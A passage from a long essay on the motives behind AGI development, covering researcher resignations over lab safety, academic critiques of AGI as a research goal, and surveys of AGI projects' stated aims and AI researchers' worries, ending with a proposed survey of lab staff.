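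This is a better defence for an existing lab than for the people who founded it. OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021 were not yet in the race, so their founders can't say they were only refusing to drop out of it. The reply also makes promises to stop alone hard to keep. Mowshowitz repeats a complaint that Anthropic's newer safety policy drops its earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show the risks were under control. But a lab can do a little by itself, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks.

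### Coxon's resignation

The argument became a public controversy in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports his view that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he said, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said no private company should start it.

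Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he worried about what would happen as the pressure grew. He thought people were using excessive fear of OpenAI and China to justify going faster.

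Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. He gave a personal estimate, not a calculated one, of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, though he said current models pose no such threat. Benton, whom he used to manage, says that Hubinger is sincere and has worked on the problem for almost a decade, since before there was much money in language models.

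Mint counted more than 125 million views of Coxon's post. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that within days the leaders of rival labs agreed it was time to slow down, and that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some AI enthusiasts saw a plot to win regulations that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and safety advocates for advice.

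### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). Addressing the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work, he said he had spent years believing whatever he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He rejected the claim that the United States must beat China and each American company's claim that only it would use AGI morally, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build AI safely.

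Bengio is also recruiting for a competing project, LawZero, a nonprofit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He told his readers that it needed people like them, and that the Canadian and German governments had just promised it more than $200 million. His own project depends on the hope that a more careful group can build powerful AI better than the companies can. He would answer that LawZero has no shareholders and is not trying to win the same race.

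### The answers of those who stayed

On the day Coxon's posts spread, Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing advanced AI at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that developers continue "due to a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief" that less responsible rivals would misuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that the most senior employees are generally the most worried, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, which reported both remarks. His explanation is more believable because he mentioned commercial incentives as well as concern about rivals.

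Others seem to have stopped asking whether the race should happen. In an interview with TIME that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people just try to make their own work as safe as possible. Benton says many safety researchers believe that either their company stops and less conscientious people take its place, or it continues and the researchers may take part in enormous harm.

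A third option for staff is to stay and make trouble. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that loud objections from employees can change what a company does, because companies are afraid their staff will decide they work for the bad guys. Bengio concedes that people at the labs have far more information and resources than the public. This gives someone who actually objects a good reason to stay, but it does little to justify keeping quiet.

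Whether leaving works better depends on who notices. Rotblat left a secret project and could not tell the public why, and the work went on without him. Coxon could speak freely, and he probably had more influence in the week after he resigned than in his four months at Anthropic. Later resignations may attract less attention, and each one also takes a worried person out of the company. Benton avoided part of that loss by going to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. He went there because he thinks the public will not demand restraint while it can't see what the labs are doing.

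## The case against making AGI the goal of AI research

Coxon, Benton and Bengio think companies are building AGI too dangerously. Other critics think AGI is the wrong goal. They often combine three claims: AGI is too ill-defined to guide science, the goal serves the people who sell it, and it crowds out better goals. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a vague goal might do little harm and a company might profit from a clear and worthwhile one.

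Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case that pursuing AGI harms science and crowds out other research, in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The sixteen authors include two researchers at Google, which is trying to build AGI. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good research goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, though all six also exist elsewhere in AI.

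### Too vague to guide science

The "illusion of consensus" occurs when people use the same word and assume that they share a goal. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) collects conflicting tests of human-level AI. Mustafa Suleyman would give a machine $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within months. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak would see whether it could make coffee in an ordinary American home. A share-trading program might pass Suleyman's test and fail Wozniak's, while a good household robot might do the reverse.

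The lack of an agreed test mattered in September 2026, when, according to Monroe's *The AGI Inquisition* (2026), Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had opened the age of AGI. Monroe, a critic of the technology industry, considers AGI a marketing term. Two months later, Epoch AI found that even a newer version of the model didn't meet Epoch's standard for staff work on any task. Altman and Epoch may not disagree, since they were applying different standards. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that AGI is better treated as a contested area of research than as a milestone that the "winning" company can declare.

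The second trap is "supercharging bad science". If researchers don't define what they are looking for, no result can prove them wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a team that saw evidence of "imagination" in a model because it could link objects to a wider visual context, an ability that may have little to do with human imagination. They also complain that researchers explore freely and then present what they find as if they had predicted it. Suppose a team tests 20 useless changes to a model, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. On average, one change will look like a success, and the team can report it as a step towards AGI.

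"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as purely technical. One example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula for universal intelligence, which looks like plain mathematics. Any measure of intelligence includes a judgement about which abilities are desirable, much as any measure of health does. Google DeepMind's scale covers only non-physical tasks, so a system could reach the top without being able to lift a patient or mend a pipe.

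"Generality debt" is named after "technical debt", the extra work that programmers face later when they take a shortcut now. Developers incur generality debt when they rely on a system's flexibility to avoid deciding what it is for. A team building software to summarise hospital records has to decide which mistakes are unacceptable and test for them, while a team building a general model can leave this to the hospital. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, and most papers that depend on the word don't specify which meaning they use.

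### Two defences of a vague goal

One reply is to define AGI better. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from research on human intelligence, including reasoning, reading and several kinds of memory, and weight them equally in a total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

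This shows that researchers can make AGI measurable, which weakens the charge that it must stay vague. But the definition still depends on judgments about how much each ability matters. It gives speed the same weight as reasoning, and a system that was perfect in every other way but couldn't form lasting memories would score 90 per cent, even though it couldn't learn a new job. Hendrycks and colleagues also say their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate, so it wouldn't settle an argument about OpenAI's economic definition.

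The other reply is that science doesn't need a precise goal. Legg has said that he had no especially clear definition when he suggested the name AGI and didn't think he needed one, because he meant a field of study rather than a particular machine. The 2025 paper *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* describes the field as well established and rigorous, and attributes the hype to the public.

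Artificial intelligence itself began under a vague name. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, criticises it as a marketing term from the start, which the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting needed to tie together unrelated projects and appeal to a funder. But researchers working under that vague name still built programs that translate languages, play Go and predict the shapes of proteins.

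Medicine is a good test of this defence. Doctors have greatly lengthened lives without agreeing on what health is, but mostly by working on particular diseases, with clear ways to tell whether a treatment worked. A vague name can unite a field while its researchers pursue precise goals. It is much less useful for judging when a goal has been reached, which is how companies racing to build AGI first are using it.

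### Who gains from the goal

One objection to AGI is that the idea brings power and money to the people selling it, which would matter even if everyone agreed on a definition. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. He says the comparison is inexact and isn't meant to dismiss the field's results. But in both cases, he argues, believers think they see a truth that others miss, hope for salvation, and hold an idea flexible enough to survive failed predictions. When GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they pushed back their dates for AGI instead of doubting that it was coming.

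The comparison helps explain why people find the belief hard to argue with, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Construction deadlines also slip, and most buildings still get finished. David Krueger, an AI researcher who thought AGI was maybe five years away, told Heaven that the real article of faith was thinking it wouldn't happen.

Heaven ends with the heads of the companies, who he thinks benefit most. A senior executive at an AI company told his magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the executive said, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were nearly here, there would be no point. The remark shows that at least one executive understood how useful a forecast can be, though a single anonymous remark can't show how companies choose their forecasts.

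In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains how such promises can last. Ordinary hype creates a feeling that an opportunity is about to close, attracts money quickly and often ends in disappointment. In "deep hype", people promise to transform civilisation at some undefined future point, so nobody can check the promise now and investment can continue for years. A company can also change what it means by AGI if its work falls short, which would be much harder for a company whose new kind of insulin doesn't work. Such promises suit venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail and a few to make enormous profits.

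This theory is built from statements by AGI's promoters and doesn't measure how much money those statements attracted. It also fits the early years better than 2026. Investors in Anthropic can now look at its sales as well as at promises, though the promise of AGI may still affect how much growth they expect.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, is more concerned about politics. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that is supposed to solve everything takes priority over every other solution. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate. He said people aren't set up to cooperate on climate change anyway, so the best hope is to build more data centres and let AGI solve it. By that reasoning, no amount of environmental damage could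 count against building AGI, and nobody has to explain how AGI would get governments to agree.

The institute also thinks that warnings about extinction help the companies by making their products look all-powerful. Philip Ball repeated this point after Coxon's resignation in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, which says the distinction between boosters and doomers is less clear than people suppose. Some warnings probably do work as advertising, but that is a poor explanation for those of Coxon, who gave up his shares, or Yudkowsky, who wants governments to ban the product. Outsiders have reason to check a belief carefully when it is profitable, but not to reject it on that basis.

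### Other things researchers could aim for

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the two remaining traps to argue that AGI displaces better goals. One is the "goal lottery", in which luck or money, rather than merit, decides what a field pursues. For decades most researchers neglected neural networks, while companies invested in expert systems, which are programs made of hand-written rules. Neural networks recovered in the 2010s partly because suitable chips happened to be available. Today researchers chase high scores on popular tests because they bring money and prestige, even when the scores are a poor measure of how well a system works in practice.

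The history of neural networks also partly supports AGI's defenders. In 2010 AGI was itself neglected, and people at conferences rolled their eyes when DeepMind's founders mentioned it, so a rule that protects unpopular research would have protected their work too.

The sixth trap, "normalized exclusion", is about who gets to choose. According to the paper, image-recognition software from large companies mistook Black people for gorillas, and the problem persisted more than eight years after it first came to light. Experts in other subjects can be left out too. The AI Now Institute describes a paper in Nature that claimed an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors in it. Cost excludes many others, since even leading universities have only a fraction of the computing power companies use.

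Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state their goals precisely, pursue many of them by different methods and let more people help to choose them. A precise goal might be to build a program that reads breast scans and misses no more than a stated number of cancers, since anyone can check whether it succeeds. The field could spread its computing power across many such goals instead of putting most of it into AGI. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center similarly recommends that funders support tools that help people work together, and cites Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy as successes.

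Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids all six traps. They doubt that avoiding the traps would be enough, because people usually want AGI as a goal to unite the field behind one vision, and the word encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". That goal is even vaguer than AGI, but they reply that researchers already have good methods for checking whether a particular technology meets people's needs.

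Whether AGI crowds out these goals depends on where the money would otherwise go. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at a health-care company, told Heaven that spending so much on "something nebulous" was a huge missed opportunity when there were real problems to solve. Krueger agreed that the industry was neglecting areas such as health care, and his agreement carries more weight because he expects AGI to arrive. But an investor who hoped to capture a share of the world's wages might not have paid for better breast scans or another Wikipedia. The argument is more convincing for researchers' time and public grants, which would have gone to other research.

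### Whether specialised AI would do better

Some critics go further and say that generality is the wrong target even for someone who only wants powerful AI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, argue that not even humans are general, because evolution made people good at the tasks they needed for survival. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with programs that are now fairly easy to write.

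Some critics of this goal rely partly on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a mathematical result about learning programs. It implies that no single method works best on every possible problem, so a program does well only if its assumptions suit the problems it faces. A system with limited energy and computing power should therefore do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks. These critics propose judging AI by how quickly it learns to outperform people at important tasks, including tasks that people can't do at all.

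Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This is true, but most possible problems are meaningless noise that nobody wants to solve. The problems people care about share features such as language, cause and effect, and objects that stay where someone puts them. So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that can do most human work, even though it rules out one that is best at everything conceivable.

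Defenders can also cite Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argued that general methods that use growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a task. Chess programs, for example, won by searching through huge numbers of moves, not by copying grandmasters. The AI Now Institute objects that pursuing AGI reinforces this lesson, which favours the few companies that already control the computers and data.

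Sutton's argument also supports general methods more than general systems. A company can use the same learning method to train one program for chess and another for Go, and neither program can play the other's game. DeepMind was founded to build AGI but also built AlphaFold, a specialised program, which suggests that pursuing AGI doesn't always crowd out specialised work. However, Google's decision to disband the AlphaFold team in 2026 suggests that pursuing AGI can still displace such work.

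### Kapoor and colleagues against Newport

Critics of AGI also disagree about how powerful AI will become. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how quickly people and organisations change will limit its effects more than technical progress will. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which also transformed society.

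Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of safety risks and regulations. Many sceptics stop there, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and how regulators would have to change. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove these obstacles and the wish to protect existing institutions from any disruption.

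They don't ask researchers to abandon AGI, but their view makes it less important to reach AGI first. If a new drug needs six years of trials, finding it six months earlier saves at most six months. Their view is harder to defend in Dean Ball's scenario, in which companies run by AI overtake the rest. Slow organisations may hold back change for a while, but not after faster competitors have put them out of business.

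Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, doubts that superintelligent machines can be built. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he wrote that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that, if they are possible at all, they are many innovations away. He dismisses the labs' hope that AI will design its own successors as a repackaged idea from the 1960s, the one in Good's paper.

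Newport thinks the pursuit is harmful even if it fails. He blames it for the attack on Hugging Face, which he says happened because OpenAI ran reckless experiments to reach a milestone on the way to superintelligence. He accepts that OpenAI's plans to sell shares may have added pressure, but his conversations with sources convinced him that futurist beliefs explain more of the labs' irresponsible behaviour. He would rather the labs made useful products and followed ordinary safety rules, and he notes that game-playing programs and self-driving cars owe little to large language models.

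If a lab built a superintelligence next year, Newport would be plainly wrong, while Kapoor and colleagues could still expect hospitals and governments to adapt slowly. Newport's post also gives little technical argument for its most important claim. It doesn't say which innovations are missing, so a reader can't tell whether the labs are getting closer to them. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes like this depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how technology changes. That may be why people who study the same models reach such different conclusions.

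### What the 2026 proofs change

General models proved major open theorems in 2026, including the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that in October OpenAI released papers by a single unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

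These results are strong evidence against the AI Now Institute's view that AI can only reflect or remix what people have already created. They also count against Goldfeder and colleagues' argument, since one model made progress on hundreds of problems without a separate program for each. A specialised system might have done the same work more cheaply, though. Newport's claim is harder to test, because a system can prove theorems without being superintelligent. He made it before the October results, however, and anyone who repeats it now should explain which missing abilities matter and why more progress of this kind wouldn't supply them.

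The proofs don't settle what AGI is. A model that proves a famous conjecture might still fail Wozniak's coffee test. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Even within mathematics, 25 Fields Medal winners objected that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding them.

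The proofs also don't resolve the complaints about who benefits from the pursuit of AGI and what other research it displaces. A company that solves famous problems becomes more valuable, and nobody knows what other researchers would have achieved with the same computers. Defenders can fairly say that a general model turned out to be a good way to reach hundreds of specific goals. Critics can reply that each theorem was the kind of goal they recommend, with a clear test of success that didn't require a definition of AGI.

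## How common each motive is among researchers

No survey has asked a representative sample of the people building AGI why they do it. The best substitutes are counts of AGI projects' stated goals, and surveys that ask AI researchers about their aims or worries. Most people who answered those surveys work at universities, so the results represent academic scientists much better than researchers at the companies now leading the field.

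### The goals of 72 projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues made the fullest count in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They read the websites, papers and interviews of 72 active AGI projects and recorded every goal that a project stated. Nineteen projects had more than one goal, so the numbers add up to more than 72:

- 38 projects had humanitarian goals, such as benefiting humanity or ending poverty and disease.
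- 26 had intellectual goals, which meant building AGI as an achievement in itself or using it to gain knowledge.
- 5 had transhumanist goals, which meant benefiting advanced biological or mechanical beings, possibly including the AGI.
- 3 wanted to make money for the people building it.
- 3 wanted to help natural ecosystems, and 3 wanted to help animals.
- 18 did not state a goal clearly enough to classify.

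Most corporate projects (26 of 45) stated humanitarian goals, while most academic projects (12 of 15) stated intellectual ones.

Three companies, GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM, explicitly rejected profit as a goal, and three others said they wanted it. These counts are hard to take literally, because they would mean that the 45 for-profit AGI corporations were as likely to reject profit as to pursue it.

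The result is partly due to Fitzgerald and colleagues counting only explicit statements by a project and its team, and ignoring the context. A company could advertise AGI as a business product and still not count as seeking profit. AGi3, one of the three that did count, had said its long-term goal was "developing and commercializing" AGI.

A looser rule would have counted more profit-seekers, but it would have required guesswork, since a company can also sell a product to pay for something else it cares about. A bigger problem is that companies gain little by saying they want money. Investors already assume it, and customers and recruits may prefer to hear about curing disease. A promise to benefit humanity is easy to make, so sincere and cynical founders will both make it. The count of 38 humanitarian projects may therefore show little more than which reason people thought worth giving in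 public.

Under the rule, a single remark could also determine how a project was classified. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent, had no identifiable goal in the 2017 survey. In 2020 it was classified as humanitarian because Hutter had written that human-level AI was worth pursuing "to reap the benefits". Judging by his equations, he may have been at least as interested in the theory.

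### Motives the categories hide

None of the survey's six categories covers building AGI before a rival does. A founder who wanted to keep AGI away from a careless competitor would probably talk about protecting humanity, and would then count as humanitarian. So would someone who hoped AGI would end ageing, if they described ageing as a disease. The five projects classed as transhumanist are therefore a minimum count of those motivated by hopes about the singularity, and the survey has no figure for fear of rivals. Fitzgerald and colleagues did look for two related goals, military advantage and personal benefit to the builders, and found no project that stated either.

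The survey also counts projects, not people. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. The four large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, and the largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Suppose ten people each run a project alone to advance knowledge, and one company runs a project with 100 staff to cure disease. Ten of the 11 projects would aim to advance knowledge, but only 9 per cent of the people would work on them.

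These numbers are now history. Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek did not exist in 2020, and the companies that did have grown enormously since.

### Whether goals changed between 2017 and 2020

In Seth Baum's 2017 survey for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, intellectual goals were more common than humanitarian ones. In the 2020 survey the order was reversed, mostly because the researchers searched more widely. They also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then added the projects that Baum had missed in 2017.

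| Stated goal | 45 projects Baum found in 2017 | 70 projects now known from 2017 | 72 projects in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanitarian | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Transhumanist | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Not clear | 10 | 17 | 18 |

With the missing projects included, humanitarian goals were already more common than intellectual goals in 2017. The share of projects with humanitarian goals then rose only from 47 to 53 per cent, while the share with intellectual goals fell from 40 to 36 per cent. Of the 39 projects that were new to the 2020 survey, 29 were private companies, and companies tend to state humanitarian goals. Searching for AGI projects in a database of companies therefore turns up more of the motives that companies profess.

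### Goals and safety

Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded what each project said about AGI safety. Eighteen had dedicated safety work, 12 acknowledged the problem without working on it, and 4 dismissed it. They found no clear position for the other 38, more than half the total, though some of those may have worked on safety without saying so.

Of the 20 projects that aimed only to help humanity, 11 at least acknowledged the problem of safety, compared with 4 of the 11 that aimed only at knowledge. This fits the objection that curiosity gives researchers no reason to stop. But the samples are small, and the gap would have almost disappeared if two more of the projects aimed at knowledge had mentioned safety. The difference between companies and universities was smaller, with 19 of 42 purely corporate projects and 5 of 13 purely academic ones at least acknowledging safety.

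### How many researchers want to build AGI

The closest later count covers people instead of projects. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, who could choose more than one goal. The most common was adding to scientific knowledge, at 72.5 per cent, followed by creating useful technology, at 58.1 per cent. Only 16.2 per cent wanted to create intelligent technology.

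Creating intelligent technology is not quite the same as creating AGI, since some people would call a good chess program intelligent. Højer and colleagues suspect that even 16.2 per cent is too high, because a questionnaire about intelligence attracts people who care about the subject. But they recruited mostly through academic mailing lists and social media, and 240 of the 303 respondents worked or studied at universities, so the figure could just as easily be too low for the whole field, which includes companies that openly pursue AGI.

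The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), an international scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. When asked about AGI, 23 per cent gave priority to pursuing it directly, while 77 per cent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits. Teun van der Weij, who posted these figures on LessWrong (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), took them as a sign that researchers do not agree on AGI as their main goal.

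That conclusion is reasonable, but the question forced people to choose between goals that many of them hold together. Someone at Anthropic who hoped to build AGI and was afraid of getting it wrong could honestly have chosen the second answer, so the 77 per cent should not be read as the share of researchers who don't want AGI. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a body, so a percentage for one topic does not necessarily describe all 475.

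In the same survey, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The press quickly generalised from this, as in The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, although two-thirds of the sample were academics and more than half were in North America. The answers also predate 2026, when general models proved major open theorems. Laboratories have changed their methods as well as the size of their models, so those proofs don't show that scaling alone will lead to AGI. But people who thought AGI was out of reach had little reason to prioritise it, and some may now answer both questions differently.

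### What AI researchers worry about

The largest of these surveys, from University College London, asked about worries instead of goals. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. They had collected 43,325 AI papers posted online since 2020 and emailed about 99,500 of the authors, chosen at random. Their response rate of 7.6 per cent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but only about 4.3 per cent of the people they emailed ended up in the final data. Although the invitations were random, the sample may not be representative, because people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to reply.

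The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common answer was malicious use (11 per cent), followed by misuse (10 per cent), misinformation (9 per cent) and the effect on jobs (7 per cent). Five per cent named hype, and only 3 per cent named existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something similarly irreversible caused by AI.

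The 3 per cent depends partly on how the team divided the answers. They put worries about controlling AI, about superintelligent or sentient systems and about people losing their power to act into separate categories. Adding these categories to existential risk would give at most about 10 per cent, and less if some answers fell into several categories. A person can also take a danger seriously without putting it first. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth held both views.

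Worries are only indirect evidence of motives, since a researcher who hopes to cure cancer may worry most about fraud. Still, someone building AGI mainly to keep it from a careless rival would probably mention catastrophe or the rival. Only 0.2 per cent of the answers, about seven people, were about international competition or conflict, although beating China is a common argument for AGI in Washington. Others may have had foreign governments in mind when they wrote about malicious use. Even so, the answers suggest that fear of rivals does not motivate most people who publish AI papers.

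Researchers mentioned profit mainly when criticising others. About 3 per cent were most worried that companies were developing AI for private gain, and a majority of the whole sample thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Asked where governments should spend more, researchers strongly favoured health care and education over military AI. These answers fit humanitarian motives, but they are weak evidence of them because researchers give up nothing by recommending government spending on hospitals.

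### Inevitability and haste

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether AGI was inevitable. Fifty-one per cent agreed, 24 per cent disagreed and the rest were neutral. The team didn't define AGI, so those who agreed may have had different machines in mind.

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry: 5 per cent did, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Ten per cent of the researchers who didn't think it was inevitable worried most about hype. Jacob Coxon described the same combination of haste and fear at Anthropic, though here the researchers who wanted AI quickly were not necessarily the ones who feared disaster.

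The link with haste has at least two possible explanations. Researchers who think AGI is coming anyway may see no point in delaying its benefits, or researchers who want AGI soon may find it easier to believe that it is coming. Højer and colleagues similarly found that researchers who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current models intelligent. A single questionnaire can't show whether the wish or the belief came first. That would take repeated interviews with the same people, to see whether those who change their minds about AGI later change their minds about speed.

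### Why people wrote their last paper

In a small survey, Michael Cook asked 27 game AI researchers why they had written a recent paper. He put this question before his list of possible motives so that the list wouldn't suggest answers. About half mentioned personal interest, and some had spent decades playing the games they studied. Five wanted the games industry to take up their work, three wanted to do something new, and nobody mentioned making money.

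Commercialisation, the lowest-rated motive overall, scored lower still among respondents under 30, at 1.5 out of 5. Cook points out that young researchers have fewer business connections and less secure careers, so the score may reflect fewer chances to make money rather than less interest in it. He also thinks some respondents may have been reluctant to admit to a financial motive.

None of the conference papers Cook read mentioned personal curiosity, and he had left his own out of his first paper about ANGELINA, a program that designs games. He built it because he found the problem interesting, but in the paper he promised that it would reduce the burden on game developers. He admits that he gave no evidence for this. As a newcomer, he had copied the reasons other papers gave because that seemed safest.

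Researchers give different reasons again when they ask for money. Cook looked at 17 large British grants for game AI and found that 80 per cent of the proposals cited their importance to the national economy. Someone who read only the grants would think the field was devoted to economic growth, even though the researchers would talk about their favourite games in casual conversation.

The survey of AGI projects by Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on public documents. University projects mentioned advancing knowledge as a goal because it is a respectable reason to give in public. Enjoying the work is less respectable, and the survey would have missed it in any project whose staff didn't mention it publicly.

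### Who is missing

The most important gap in all these surveys is information about the staff of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Industry researchers made up about a fifth of the samples that Højer and colleagues and AAAI collected, and 23 per cent of the University College London sample worked in either industry or government. None of the three reported separate results for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so an engineer at a bank and someone training the next large model both count as industry.

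A bigger sample of the whole field wouldn't solve this. Suppose 100 of the 3,718 people who described their main worry had worked at frontier labs, and half of them named extinction. Those 50 would add only 1.3 percentage points to the share naming extinction, so the field would still appear to worry mostly about other things. The opinions of a few hundred people may have the most influence over what companies build, but they barely change an average over thousands.

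Company researchers do seem to think differently. In the University College London survey, those at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype as their main worry (7 per cent compared with 4 per cent). O'Donovan and colleagues argue that people who work closely with a technology tend to be less certain about it than people who watch from a distance. Frontier lab staff would be the best test of that idea, but the evidence on them is mixed. Samuel Marks's remark about worried senior staff at Anthropic suggests that closeness can also make people more convinced of the danger.

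Sampling from published papers also misses most of the people who build data centres, sell products or decide what a company will work on. As companies publish less, it will miss more of their scientists too. The University College London questionnaire was only in English, and only 8 per cent of the respondents who named a country worked in China. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched mainly in English, and could not include secret projects. They later learned of six that had been active in 2017 but were not publicly known at the time.

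### A survey that would count motives

People at the labs have answered surveys before. GovAI's *New Survey* describes a survey of safety and governance experts that included staff from companies trying to build AGI, and Anthropic has polled its own employees about what they expect AI to achieve. Outsiders should run a survey of motives, though, because employees may not tell their employer that they are there for the money or that they think the company is reckless. The organisers could find staff through professional networking profiles, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did to estimate the size of some projects, and should invite managers and engineers as well as scientists. They should collect few personal details, since a job title and a nationality together might identify someone on a small team.

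The first question could be Cook's open one, about why people did their most recent piece of work. After that, the survey should try to separate motives that usually lead to the same behaviour:

- If every rival stopped tomorrow, would you want your company to continue? Someone who, like Joseph Rotblat, is only afraid of rivals should say no.
- If an equally careful lab built AGI six months before yours, would you be pleased? Someone who mainly wants cures for disease should say yes, while someone who wants to make the discovery might be disappointed.
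- Have you ever turned down a better-paid job to do this work? This asks about something people have actually done, which is harder to get wrong than a guess about how they would behave.

People will still understate motives that embarrass them, but a survey can estimate how many hold such a motive without identifying them. Half the staff see four harmless reasons for working at a lab, such as liking their colleagues, and say only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus "I want to get rich". If the first group averages 2.0 reasons and the second 2.6, then about 60 per cent of the second group counted money.

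This method would need about a thousand replies. If the number of reasons typically varies by about one from person to person, two groups of 500 would give a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points either way. With two groups of 100 it would be about 28 points, too wide to tell whether money motivates a third of the staff or nearly all of them. Getting a thousand replies probably means persuading several rival companies to let their staff take part.

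## Whether the labs' conduct matches their stated motives

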